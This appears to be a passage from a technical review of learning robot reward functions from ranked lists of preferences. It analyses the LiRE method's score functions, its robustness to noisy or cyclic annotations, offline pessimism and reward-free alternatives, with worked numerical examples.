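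In synthetic tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83% of the data. Real response times didn't help on MultiPref, possibly because they included the time annotators spent filling in categories and justifications. Ranking comparisons by how much each pair's four annotators agreed worked better. It raised accuracy on the separate test by 3.0 percentage points and matched the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving is smaller if one has to pay for four answers per pair to measure agreement.

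Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies for three simulated robots and a highway-merging task, measuring strength by differences in true return. The policies generally improved, but the improvements were often within the margin of error.

### How the score function fills in the gaps

A ranked list has none of these extra signals, but a trained reward network still assigns every segment a number. The score function largely determines the spacing between those numbers.

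The standard model sets a segment's strength to exp(R), while LiRE sets it to R itself:

P(A ≻ B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

The probability that one segment is preferred to another depends on the difference between their rewards in the exponential form and on the ratio in the linear form. Rewards of 2 and 1 give the better segment a 73% chance of being preferred under the exponential form and 67% under the linear one. If we add 10 to both rewards, the exponential form still gives 73%, but the linear form gives only 52%. If we multiply both by 10, the linear form still gives 67%, but the exponential form gives 99.995%. Preferences therefore determine the rewards only up to an added constant under the exponential form, and only up to a common factor under the linear form.

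The linear form works only with positive rewards, so Choi and colleagues use 1 + tanh for each step's reward, which lies between 0 and 2. The linear form also changes how training moves the rewards. Suppose segment A has a reward of 2, segment B has a reward of 1, and the annotator prefers A. The derivatives of the loss are −0.17 for A and +0.33 for B, so gradient descent lowers B's reward twice as much as it raises A's. Under the exponential form, the two changes are always equal in size.

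To see what this does to the gaps, take an error-free ranking of three segments, and fix the worst at 0.1 and the best at 10. The middle segment has reward x. Under the exponential form, the pairwise loss that depends on x is

log(1 + exp(−(x − 0.1))) + log(1 + exp(−(10 − x)))

The first term pushes x up and the second pushes it down. They balance halfway between the ends, at x = 5.05. Under the linear form, the loss is lowest where

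x / (x + 0.1) × 10 / (10 + x)

is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives x² = 0.1 × 10, so x = 1. The middle segment therefore gets 5.05 or 1 depending on the score function, whether its true reward is 0.5 or 9.

Using a listwise loss instead of a pairwise one makes almost no difference here. Fitting the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce likelihood gives 5.05 again under the exponential form and 1.005 under the linear form. The table shows the same calculation for five ranked segments, using the pairwise loss on all ten pairs.

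| Rank | Exponential form | Linear form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best, fixed) | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.05 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 (worst, fixed) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The exponential form spaces the segments almost evenly. If the list is a random sample of the recordings, the reward is then something like a percentile, since it depends on how many recordings are worse. In a dataset where most attempts fail, much of the reward range would be spent on differences between failures. The linear form puts the bottom half of this list in 9% of the range and leaves the rest for the top half. That may suit a task in which the policy mainly needs to distinguish a success from a near miss, and Choi and colleagues' policies usually did better with it. But the annotator did not report the larger gaps at the top, which are an assumption of the model.

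A real reward network won't reproduce these values exactly, because its segments share weights and its training stops early.

### Is a linear score just an exponentiated reward?

Choi and colleagues state that training with the linear form has the same effect as training with the exponential form and then exponentiating the reward. This is true if each segment has its own freely adjustable reward.

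This no longer holds when the segment reward is a sum of step rewards, as it is in LiRE. Take segments of two steps, where an idle step has a reward of 0 and a pressing step a reward of 1. Under the exponential form, two idle steps have a strength of 1, a mixed segment has 2.72, and two pressing steps have 7.39. A linear model can match the first and last strengths by giving an idle step 0.5 and a pressing step 3.69. The mixed segment then has a strength of 4.19 instead of 2.72, so it beats two idle steps 81% of the time instead of 73%. No other step rewards match all three strengths, because the linear model always puts the mixed segment's strength halfway between the other two.

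Exponentiating the step rewards can reverse the order of segments. A segment with step rewards of 0 and 3 has a lower sum than one with 2 and 2. After exponentiating each step, the sums are 21.1 and 14.8, so the worse segment ranks higher. The linear score function therefore changes how step rewards combine into a segment's score, as well as how far apart the segments are.

### Estimated and true rewards in LiRE

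Choi and colleagues plotted estimated rewards against true rewards for a task in which the robot closes a box. They trained networks on 500 answers, using either separate pairs or ranked lists and either score function, and scaled the estimated and true rewards to run from 0 to 25. The estimates from ranked lists followed the true rewards more closely than those from separate pairs. The linear score function spread out the estimates for segments with high true rewards, as expected from the calculation above. Plots for the button task showed a similar pattern.

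The plots show only segments used in training. Ranked lists involve fewer segments and compare each with many others, so a closer fit on those segments is unsurprising. That fit doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for the rest of the dataset.

The plots also report the ordinary Pearson correlation, which depends on both order and spacing. Suppose three segments have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and the network estimates 0, 5 and 10. The correlation is 0.91, although the middle segment's estimate is far from its true reward. To separate spacing from order, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the *Pearson distance correlation*, which compares the absolute gaps between items instead of their rewards. The true gaps are 1, 9 and 10, and the estimated gaps are 5, 5 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.59. Choi and colleagues didn't report such a measure, so the closer fit in their plots could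 come entirely from a better order.

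## What happens when answers are noisy or inconsistent?

The pairs that LiRE infers are only as accurate as the answers they are based on. Besides transitivity, Choi and colleagues assume *completeness*, which means that the annotator can answer every question with "better", "worse" or "equal".

Completeness can fail when two segments are good in different ways. An annotator may be unable to say whether a fast, rough press of the button is better than a slow, gentle one, and will probably answer "equal". LiRE then places the new segment in the other one's group and treats it as preferred to every segment in the lower groups. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by letting people declare two clips incomparable.

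Transitivity can fail because annotators make mistakes or because their preferences are cyclic. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of transitivity may not always hold. LiRE can't detect either kind of failure, because annotators never get a question whose answer follows from earlier ones.

### One wrong answer in a binary search

In a correctly ordered list of 15 segments without ties, numbered from 1 (worst) to 15 (best), a new segment belongs between 12 and 13. The annotator first compares it with segment 8 and wrongly calls it worse. The search moves to the lower half, where the annotator correctly calls it better than 4, 6 and 7. The new segment therefore ends up just below 8, and LiRE labels it as worse than segments 8 to 12, although it is better than all five.

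If the answers after a mistake are correct, the new segment ends up as close as possible to the point where the search went wrong. The number of wrong pairs therefore equals how many places the segment is from its correct position. Averaged over the 16 possible positions, a single mistake produces 4.5 wrong pairs if it comes in the first answer, 2.5 in the second, 1.5 in the third and 1 in the fourth.

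The table shows what happens if every answer has the same chance of being wrong.

| Chance of a wrong answer | All four answers right | Wrong pairs, out of 15 | Share of pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0.97 | 6.5% |
| 30% | 24% | 3.06 | 20% |

At the 30% error rate, most searches contain a mistake, but only a fifth of the resulting pairs are wrong, compared with 30% of separate pairs. The errors in the list are also milder because they always involve the segments closest to the correct position, whereas a random flip in a separate pair can just as easily put the worst segment above the best.

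This calculation somewhat overstates the list's accuracy, because it assumes that the first 15 segments are in the right order. In a real list, earlier mistakes misdirect later searches. The wrong pairs also come in clusters that share a segment, so they don't average out as independent errors would.

### Mistakes on close pairs

People presumably make mistakes more often on some pairs than on others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, most mistakes involve segments with similar rewards. Suppose neighbours in the list of 15 differ by 1 in reward and the new segment lies halfway between 12 and 13. If every answer is correct, the search compares it with segments 8, 12, 14 and 13, in that order. The chances of a wrong answer are 1%, 38%, 18% and 38%, respectively.

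Under Bradley–Terry, all four answers are right only 31% of the time, compared with 66% for uniform flips at 10%. Yet the expected number of wrong pairs for this position is almost the same, 0.97 under Bradley–Terry and 0.93 with uniform flips, because the mistakes under Bradley–Terry tend to be smaller. The new segment lands five or more places too low about 1% of the time under Bradley–Terry, compared with 10% with uniform flips.

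Maystre and Grossglauser prove a general version of this for Quicksort, an algorithm that compares every item with one randomly chosen item, the *pivot*, and then sorts the items on each side of it in the same way. They measure the *displacement* of the finished ranking, which is the sum of each item's distance from its correct rank. A wrong answer about two items d places apart adds at most 2d to the bound on displacement, including the effects of later inferences based on that answer.

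If answers follow Bradley–Terry and neighbouring items differ in reward by 1 on average, the expected displacement is at most 4 places per item, regardless of the list's length. No method that compares each pair at most once can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Displacement is much worse for long lists if every comparison is equally likely to be wrong. At a 10% error rate, a tenth of the items end up on the wrong side of the first pivot, including some that belong far from it, so the average displacement grows with the length of the list.

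Maystre and Grossglauser also use a result by Nir Ailon. With Bradley–Terry answers, Quicksort places item A above item C with exactly the probability that A would win a direct comparison, so inferred pairs are as reliable as direct answers. Take rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with B as the pivot. The answers put A above B and B above C with probability 0.534, and produce the reverse order with probability 0.072. So when the pivot separates A from C, A ranks above C in 0.534 / (0.534 + 0.072) = 88% of cases, which is also A's chance of beating C directly. The theorem doesn't cover binary insertion, which chooses its comparisons differently, so it may not hold for LiRE's lists.

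### LiRE's noise experiment

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE with a simulated annotator that made random mistakes. The annotator reversed a preference with probability p and turned a tie into a win with probability p/2 for each side. They varied p from 0 to 0.3 and compared LiRE with learning from separate pairs, using the linear score function for both.

Success rates fell less for LiRE than for separate pairs as p increased. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% of preferences reversed did better than separate pairs with no errors. This fits the calculation above, in which the share of wrong pairs in a ranked list is smaller than the annotator's error rate. But LiRE also started well ahead on that task, perhaps partly because of its longer training.

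Uniform flips are a harsh test in that they include gross mistakes a careful person would rarely make, but the test is easy in other ways. The errors are independent, so the test doesn't represent an annotator who consistently overrates fast movements. The true rewards also stay transitive, while Choi and colleagues concede that real preferences can violate transitivity even when every answer is sincere. They offer a trial with human answers as further support, but a single co-author gave all the answers.

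### Near-copies and Luce's axiom

The Plackett–Luce model makes stronger assumptions than Bradley–Terry, because it describes whole rankings as well as pairs. Its weak point is Luce's choice axiom, which fails for near-identical segments.

This failure can bias the estimated rewards. Suppose three segments, A, B and B′, are equally good, and B′ is a near-copy of B. An annotator always ranks B and B′ next to each other in random order, and is equally likely to put A above both or below both. With unlimited rankings from this annotator, the different ways of fitting them give the following results.

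| What one fits | Estimated reward of A, minus that of B |
|---|---|
| All pairs, with the Bradley–Terry loss | 0 |
| The whole ranking, with the Plackett–Luce likelihood | −0.25 |
| Only the first choice | +0.69 |

The first choice alone makes A look too good, because A wins it half the time against two rivals. But whenever B or B′ comes first, A loses the second choice to the other copy. This second effect is larger in the full likelihood, so A is rated too low. Rank breaking gets the right answer because each segment beats each of the others exactly half the time.

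*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the pairwise loss equals, up to a constant, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the true pairwise probabilities and those of the fitted model. If the true pairwise probabilities fit Bradley–Terry, minimising the loss recovers them, whatever process produced the data. Rank breaking of complete rankings therefore requires only the pairwise probabilities to fit the model, whereas the Plackett–Luce likelihood requires the whole distribution of rankings to fit.

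Bradley–Terry can also fail on near-copies. If B′ is visibly but very slightly better than B, an annotator may always prefer B′ to B but be undecided between A and either of them. No set of rewards fits these probabilities. Minimizing the pairwise loss gives rewards under which B′ beats B 82% of the time and A 68% of the time, so a trivial improvement produces a reward gap of 1.5.

Rankings do contain information that could help here. In the example with indistinguishable copies, A never comes in the middle, which shows that the annotator's errors about B and B′ are correlated. Pairwise comparisons can't show this. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a model with normally distributed errors, choices from sets of three are necessary and sufficient to recover such correlations. But neither Plackett–Luce nor rank breaking uses this information, so using it would require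 a different model.

### When preferences are nearly certain

Even a correct model can make unstable predictions if some preferences are close to 0% or 100%. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three options. The data say that the first beats the third 99% of the time, and that the third beats the second 2% of the time. Two trained models agree on the second figure but learn 99.99% and 98.01% for the first. Under Bradley–Terry, one model then predicts that the first option beats the second 99.5% of the time, and the other predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

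This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the probability approaches 100%. A probability of 98.01% corresponds to a reward gap of 3.9, and 99.99% to a gap of 9.2. This difference in reward becomes apparent when the model compares the first option with one closer to it in reward.

Xu and Kankanhalli compare how often this happens in the two models. They consider all possible values of two input probabilities and measure the area in which an output probability changes more than M times as fast as one of the inputs. For M = 2, this area is 0.074 for Bradley–Terry and at most 0.042 for Plackett–Luce rankings of three or more. The area is smaller for Plackett–Luce at every M above 1, and they conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust.

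However, the theorem compares the probability that one option beats another, under Bradley–Terry, with the probability of one complete ranking, under Plackett–Luce. The ranking probability is a product of several factors below 1, so it has less room to change. The pairwise probabilities inside a Plackett–Luce model still follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with the same sensitivity. The theorem therefore doesn't show that rewards estimated from rankings are more stable. Xu and Kankanhalli didn't test this in their experiments either, since they trained language models only on pairwise preferences about animals.

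A ranked list may still help because it compares each segment with many others, including its neighbours, so no important reward gap has to be estimated from the difference between two nearly certain preferences.

### Annotators who disagree

The inconsistencies so far have come from one annotator, but most large datasets combine answers from several people. A 50–50 split on a pair can then have different causes. Everyone may be guessing, half may firmly prefer one segment and half the other, or everyone may consider the segments equal but have to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way answers aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

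Two changes to the questions can show why answers are inconsistent. Letting people answer "equal" reveals ties that a forced choice would hide, and LiRE already does this. Asking the same person the same question twice separates guesswork from firm disagreement, because people with firm opinions give the same answer both times, even when they disagree with each other. LiRE never repeats a question, so it lacks this check.

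A single reward fitted to a mixed group differs from the group's average reward. Suppose two annotators prefer A to B with a reward gap of 3, and a third prefers B with a gap of 10. B's average reward is 1.33 higher than A's. But A wins 64% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives A a reward 0.55 higher than B's. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a standard method of training language models on mixed preferences follows the *Borda count*, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. It also notes that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

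A single reward can also fail to capture any of the preferences. If half the annotators rank the segments in one order and the other half in exactly the reverse order, with the same gaps between segments, every pair splits 50–50. The pairwise loss then gives every segment the same reward, just as it would if no annotator had a preference. The disagreement is visible in complete rankings, where the two opposite orders keep appearing.

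Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use rankings to learn several rewards at once. Their example is a robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves. One person prefers the shelf for fruit, which is full, and another prefers one with more space. They assume M reward functions, each responsible for an unknown share αₘ of the answers, so the probability of a ranking π is

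P(π) = Σ αₘ Pₘ(π)

where Pₘ is the Plackett–Luce probability under reward function m. The algorithm estimates the rewards and the shares together, without knowing who gave which ranking.

This only works if the rankings are long enough. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that pairs can't in general separate two groups, but rankings of four items can. Myers and colleagues give a sufficient condition for larger numbers of groups, which holds for almost all sets of parameters. By this condition, rankings of six items can separate two groups, and rankings of eight items can separate six groups.

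Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of annotators with different rewards, each pair giving 15 rankings of six recordings. The error of a two-reward model fell as the number of rankings grew, while the median error of a single-reward model hardly changed. They also ran two studies with people. In one, participants ranked attempts to fly a simulated lunar lander after being given a hidden instruction to favour either a soft landing or a long flight. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35%. Both conditions used rankings, so the studies don't compare rankings with pairs.

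The method assumes that the researcher knows the number of groups and that each reward is a weighted sum of known features. Offline robot data rarely meet the second condition. A simpler precaution for LiRE is to have a single person build each list. A list that combines several people's answers may match nobody's preferences, and no later analysis can separate their answers.

### Preferences that go in circles

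A single annotator can also have cyclic preferences without making any mistakes. This can happen when someone judges three segments on speed, precision and gentleness, and prefers whichever segment in each pair is better on two of those criteria.

| Segment | Speed | Precision | Gentleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | worst | best | middle |
| C | middle | worst | best |

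B beats A on precision and gentleness, C beats B on speed and gentleness, and A beats C on speed and precision. These preferences violate even *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires only that the items can be ordered so that the higher of any two wins at least half the time. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) lists this as the loosest of its conditions, and Bradley–Terry is a much narrower special case of it.

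LiRE turns the cycle into a ranking that depends on which comparison happens to come first. Suppose the list already has B above A. If the annotator compares C with B first, C wins and goes to the top, so LiRE infers that C beats A. If the annotator compares C with A first, C loses and goes to the bottom, so LiRE infers that B beats C. Either inference contradicts the annotator's preference, and the finished list doesn't show the inconsistency.

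If a dataset contains all three direct answers, the pairwise loss gives A, B and C equal rewards, since each has one win and one loss. No single reward can do better, but equal rewards still hide the cycle. It would never show up in pairs that share no segments. If several lists were built from the same segments in different orders, the cycle would show up as contradictions between the lists, but this uses answers that could have covered new segments.

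Choi and colleagues note that cycles are a problem for every method that learns a single number per segment. They suggest asking about each quality separately and building one list for each. In the example, this gives three consistent rankings but takes about three times as many answers, and someone still has to decide how to weigh speed against gentleness.

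## What does learning from a fixed dataset demand of the estimated reward?

A reward estimate can be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy, because the policy is trained to choose the actions with the highest estimated reward. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 equally good movements, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero, but the highest of the 100 estimates is typically about 2.5 too high. Now suppose the movements differ in quality, and the estimate is exact for 99 of them but 10 points too high for the worst. The average error is 0.1, yet the policy may choose the worst movement every time.

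Offline, annotators never get the chance to mark that movement down, so the algorithm has to allow for such errors in advance.

### Valuing a policy by its worst plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues do this with pessimism. Rewards are again weighted sums of known features φ, with unknown weights θ, and in the basic setting a policy picks one action in each state. Their algorithm has four steps (leaving out a small regularisation term):

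1. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood. Call the result θ̂.
2. Calculate a matrix Σ, the average of (φ(A) − φ(B))(φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ over all compared pairs. It records how much the compared actions differed in each direction of the feature space.
3. Form a *confidence set* of all weights θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂)) is at most f. The radius f shrinks as 1/√n with the number of answers n, and its size guarantees that the set contains the true weights with high probability.
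4. Value each policy by the lowest reward that any weights in the set would give it, and choose the policy with the highest such value.

If m stands for the average features of the actions a policy chooses, the minimum in step 4 has a simple formula:

pessimistic value = (m − v)ᵀ θ̂ − f · √((m − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − v))

The first part is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a deduction for uncertainty. The vector v is a fixed reference point, needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

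The square root is the *coverage term*. It is small if the compared pairs often differed in the features that distinguish the policy from the reference, and large if they rarely did.

With high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most 2f times the best policy's coverage term. As long as the true weights lie in the confidence set, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The chosen policy's pessimistic value is at least as high as the best policy's, so its shortfall can't exceed the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values. That gap is at most 2f times the coverage term.

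The data therefore need to cover only good behaviour. Poor coverage of bad policies does no harm, since a large deduction only makes them look worse. If the data don't cover the best policy, the same guarantee holds relative to any policy they do cover.

### Four actions

Zhu and colleagues show with a small example that the deduction can be essential. The example has one state and four actions. All but one of the answers compare action 1 with action 2, and the remaining answer compares action 2 with action 3. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 answers, with action 3 as the reference.

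| Action | Features | True reward | Estimate after a misleading answer | Coverage term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 31.6 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 31.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Action 3 has a reward 1 higher than action 2, but under the Bradley–Terry model the annotator prefers action 2 with probability 0.27. If the annotator does prefer action 2, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a large positive weight, limited only by a bound on the size of the weights. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, then chooses action 1 and gets 1.0 less reward than it could have.

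Additional answers don't help, because they all concern the first pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every sample size. For large samples it is close to 0.27, which is the chance of the misleading answer times the loss of 1.0.

The pessimistic policy avoids this. For actions 1 and 2, the coverage term grows as √n while f shrinks as 1/√n, so the deduction never disappears. For action 4, the coverage term stays near 1, so the deduction shrinks to zero. The policy therefore eventually chooses the best action. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 answers, and only the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero.

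How often an action appears in the data is a poor measure of its coverage. Action 4 appears in no comparison, but it differs from action 3 in the same feature that separates action 1 from action 2, so the answers comparing actions 1 and 2 determine its value. Action 1 appears 999 times, but only one answer connects it to action 3.

The example is deliberately extreme. If a fixed share of the questions were about the second pair, the maximum-likelihood estimate would converge, and so would the greedy policy. Pessimism matters when few answers cover something the policy could exploit.

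### From single choices to robot recordings

The result carries over to rankings with few changes. Σ averages over all pairs within each ranking, and the value of f depends on whether the estimator uses the full Plackett–Luce likelihood or rank breaking. The greedy policy can still fail, because a pairwise comparison is a ranking of two items.

For whole trajectories, φ becomes the sum of the features over the steps. The value of a policy then depends on which states it reaches. Zhu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the transition probabilities between states are known, but an offline dataset contains only samples of the transitions. The guarantee also weakens exponentially as trajectories get longer, because their total rewards can differ so much that the outcome of a comparison is nearly certain.

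Neural networks are a bigger obstacle because their features change during training, so there is no fixed Σ for calculating a confidence set. Zhu and colleagues suggest existing offline algorithms, including IQL, as rough substitutes. But IQL guards only against unrecorded actions and uses the reward labels as given. If the reward network overrates a recorded action, IQL will imitate it.

Choi and colleagues don't add any caution about the reward in LiRE either. Averaging their three reward networks smooths out some errors but doesn't penalise steps on which the networks disagree. One could subtract a multiple of the disagreement from the average, similar to the formula above, but three networks trained on the same answers can all make the same mistake.

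### Fewer segments, more comparisons

With 500 preference answers, separate pairs can cover 1,000 segments, but LiRE's lists cover only about 237.

Suppose 0.5% of the recorded segments show some important behaviour, such as the gripper slipping off the button. A random sample of 1,000 segments has a 0.7% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 237 has a 30% chance. If the sample includes none, the reward network can only estimate the behaviour's reward by generalising from other segments.

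Lists lose much less for common behaviour. Two randomly drawn segments differ in their features by the same amount on average whether they are in a separate pair or in a list, so the expected Σ is the same, although Σ varies more from sample to sample when there are fewer segments. Lists also rank each segment against many others, which guards against the problem in the four-action example, where a single answer linked two parts of the data.

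The narrower sample doesn't seem to have hurt performance on the tasks that Choi and colleagues tested. A single long list, which should contain the fewest segments, gave the best results on both tasks where they varied the list length. But successful segments were probably common in their data, because they recorded policies during training and stopped when those policies succeeded about half the time (between 32% and 78%, depending on the task). A dataset with only a few successes would be a harder test for lists and might well favour separate pairs.

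### When the missing constant changes the policy

The constant that comparisons leave undetermined under the exponential model can change which policy is best when episodes differ in length. Adding c to every step's reward changes the return of an episode of T steps by

c · (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in Choi and colleagues' experiments. The constant therefore acts as a bonus or a penalty for keeping the episode going.

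Suppose one recorded attempt succeeds and ends after 50 steps, with an average estimated reward of 0.8 per step. Another runs for 200 steps without succeeding and averages 0.4. If each reward is constant over time, the discounted returns are 31.6 and 34.6, so the failed attempt looks better. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward changes the returns to 11.8 and −8.7, which makes the successful attempt look far better. Both sets of rewards agree equally well with every comparison of two 25-step segments.

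Choi and colleagues rescale the rewards to between 0 and 1, so every step has a reward of at least zero and delay is never penalised. This would be risky in a task where the aim is to finish early.

LiRE's linear score function avoids this ambiguity in principle, because it leaves only a common factor undetermined, and that factor does not affect which policy is best. But the zero point comes from an assumption about how annotators choose, and the rescaling moves it anyway.

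Comparing segments of different lengths would provide some information about the constant, since it would no longer cancel. Annotators would then have to judge whether ten more steps of mediocre behaviour are better than none, which is not easy.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline algorithms can sometimes learn good policies from wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard benchmark data with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then trained policies on tasks such as making a simulated one-legged robot hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true reward. This happened with several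 algorithms, including IQL, on dozens of datasets.

Li and colleagues explain this with a grid world in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key stays there for good. A pessimistic algorithm assigns the lowest possible value wherever the recordings end. It therefore chooses the paths along which the recordings continue longest, which lead to the key, even if the reward is zero everywhere. Imitating the data fails because many recorded paths end in the lava.

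They call this preference for staying within the data a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it receives while staying within the recorded states and actions. If every policy that stays within them is good, as when an optimal policy produced all the data, almost any reward will do.

In general, the estimated reward has to give a roughly correct ranking of the policies that stay within the data, and it can be badly wrong about everything else. Online learning demands more, since an exploring policy can go anywhere. The demand also grows with the variety of the data. More diverse data makes it possible to learn a better policy from a good reward, but it also increases the ways a bad reward can cause harm. The data can also be biased against the behaviour the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce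 it.

The survival instinct complicates research on reward estimation, because if a policy does well with a reward of zero, its success is not evidence that an estimated reward is good. Choi and colleagues therefore collected new datasets and repeated the test with wrong rewards, using IQL. The table shows success rates on five of their eight main tasks.

| Task | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
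|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 93.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Lever-pull | 98.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Button-press-topdown | 88.3% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Sweep-into | 78.8% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| Drawer-open | 100.0% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |

On these data the reward clearly matters. The recordings contain plenty of failures, so staying close to them isn't enough.

The zero-reward column is also a useful baseline for other results. With 500 separate pairs and the usual exponential score function, pairwise estimation reached 24.8% on the sweep-into task, the same as with zero reward. On the button task it reached 9.6%, slightly less than with zero reward.

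The test doesn't show how accurate a reward has to be, because none of its three wrong rewards is even partly right. A more informative test would use a reward that keeps the true order of the segments and changes only the gaps between them, since that error can remain even when the ranking is perfect.

### Learning a policy without a reward model

One way to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the estimated reward is to train it without estimating a reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) do this in *Contrastive Preference Learning* by training the policy directly on the comparisons. They adopt Knox and colleagues' assumption that people judge a segment by how close its decisions come to the best possible ones.

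The quantity that measures this is the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better or worse it is than following the best policy from that state. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for its return, the advantage has a convenient form. It equals α · log p(a | s), where p(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α sets how much variety counts. The score of a segment is then

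S(A) = α Σ γᵗ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

and S takes the place of the segment reward R in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training adjusts the policy's own probabilities until they agree with the annotators' answers, with no reward network and no reinforcement learning.

If α and γ equal 1 and the policy gives the actions in a two-step segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the segment has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A second segment whose actions have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 has a strength of 0.02. The model then predicts that an annotator prefers the first segment with probability 0.20 / 0.22, or 91%. If the annotator prefers the second segment, training makes that segment's actions more likely.

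This also removes the undetermined constant. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so their logarithms can't all increase by the same amount.

The method extends to rankings by replacing R with S in the Plackett–Luce likelihood. Each segment in turn is then treated as a positive example, and all the segments ranked below it as negative ones. Hejna and colleagues point out that this is the InfoNCE loss, a standard tool for learning representations of images and other data. In their main experiments, however, they used the pairwise loss even when they had a complete ranking.

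Coverage remains a problem because, with limited data, many policies fit the preferences equally well, including some that mostly take actions absent from the dataset. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the losing segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the winner scores −2 and the loser −3. With λ = 0.5, the difference that enters the loss is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. If the policy makes the recorded actions in both segments more likely, so that both scores rise by 1, the difference becomes 0 and the loss falls from 0.97 to 0.69. Without λ, the difference would be 1 in both cases, so the loss would not favor the policy that stays closer to the data.

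Their experiments compare "sparse" and "dense" datasets, which resembles the choice between pairs and lists. In the sparse datasets, each segment appears in one pair, so 20,000 segments, for example, give 10,000 pairs. In the dense datasets, a program compares every segment with every other, which amounts to a full ranking, and 2,500 segments give about 3.1 million pairs.

When the policy was given the positions of the robot and objects, Contrastive Preference Learning beat a two-step method with a reward model and IQL on five of six robot-arm tasks using sparse data. It did even better with dense data, although the dense data covered fewer states and actions. When Hejna and colleagues kept the number of segments at 5,000 and added comparisons, their method improved on every task but one. The two-step method benefited less and sometimes got worse.

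These results favour many comparisons per segment over many segments, but the two approaches need different amounts of annotation. Sorting 2,500 segments by binary insertion could take nearly 26,000 answers, against 10,000 for the sparse dataset. The labels also came from a program that compared segments by their advantages, exactly as the method assumes.

Reward-free methods did less well in Choi and colleagues' tests, where the program judged segments by their summed rewards. They trained two such methods on 500 separate pairs. *Inverse Preference Learning* beat pairwise reward estimation on three of eight tasks, including the button task (34.7% against 9.6%). On the drawer task it reached only 19.0%, against 98.1% for pairwise estimation and 25.7% for a reward of zero. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization* did worse than pairwise estimation on seven of the eight tasks. The results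 don't show whether ranked lists would have helped either method, since both were trained only on separate pairs.

In *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026) build caution into the comparisons by training a policy to prefer successful recordings both to failed ones and to artificial behaviour generated outside the range of the data. The policy learns directly that unfamiliar behaviour is bad, without a separate estimate of that behaviour's value. They report large improvements over existing methods on tasks where rewards are rare. The same idea could work with a ranked list, by placing artificial segments below all the recorded ones without collecting more preference labels. However, this would also teach the policy to avoid any good behaviour missing from the recordings.

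## Do policies trained on rewards from ranked lists perform better?

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on rewards from ranked lists performed better, often by a wide margin. With 1,000 answers, policies trained with LiRE closed a box in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 17.1% for the standard method, which uses separate pairs. But LiRE changes the score function as well as the data, and its reward networks get far more training. Ranked lists still seem to help on some tasks after accounting for these differences, though by less than the headline results suggest. Independent tests have also found smaller gains.

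### LiRE's benchmark

Choi and colleagues took eight tasks from Meta-World, a widely used collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task they recorded three training runs of an online algorithm that received the true reward. Their simulated annotator then gave each method 500 or 1,000 answers.

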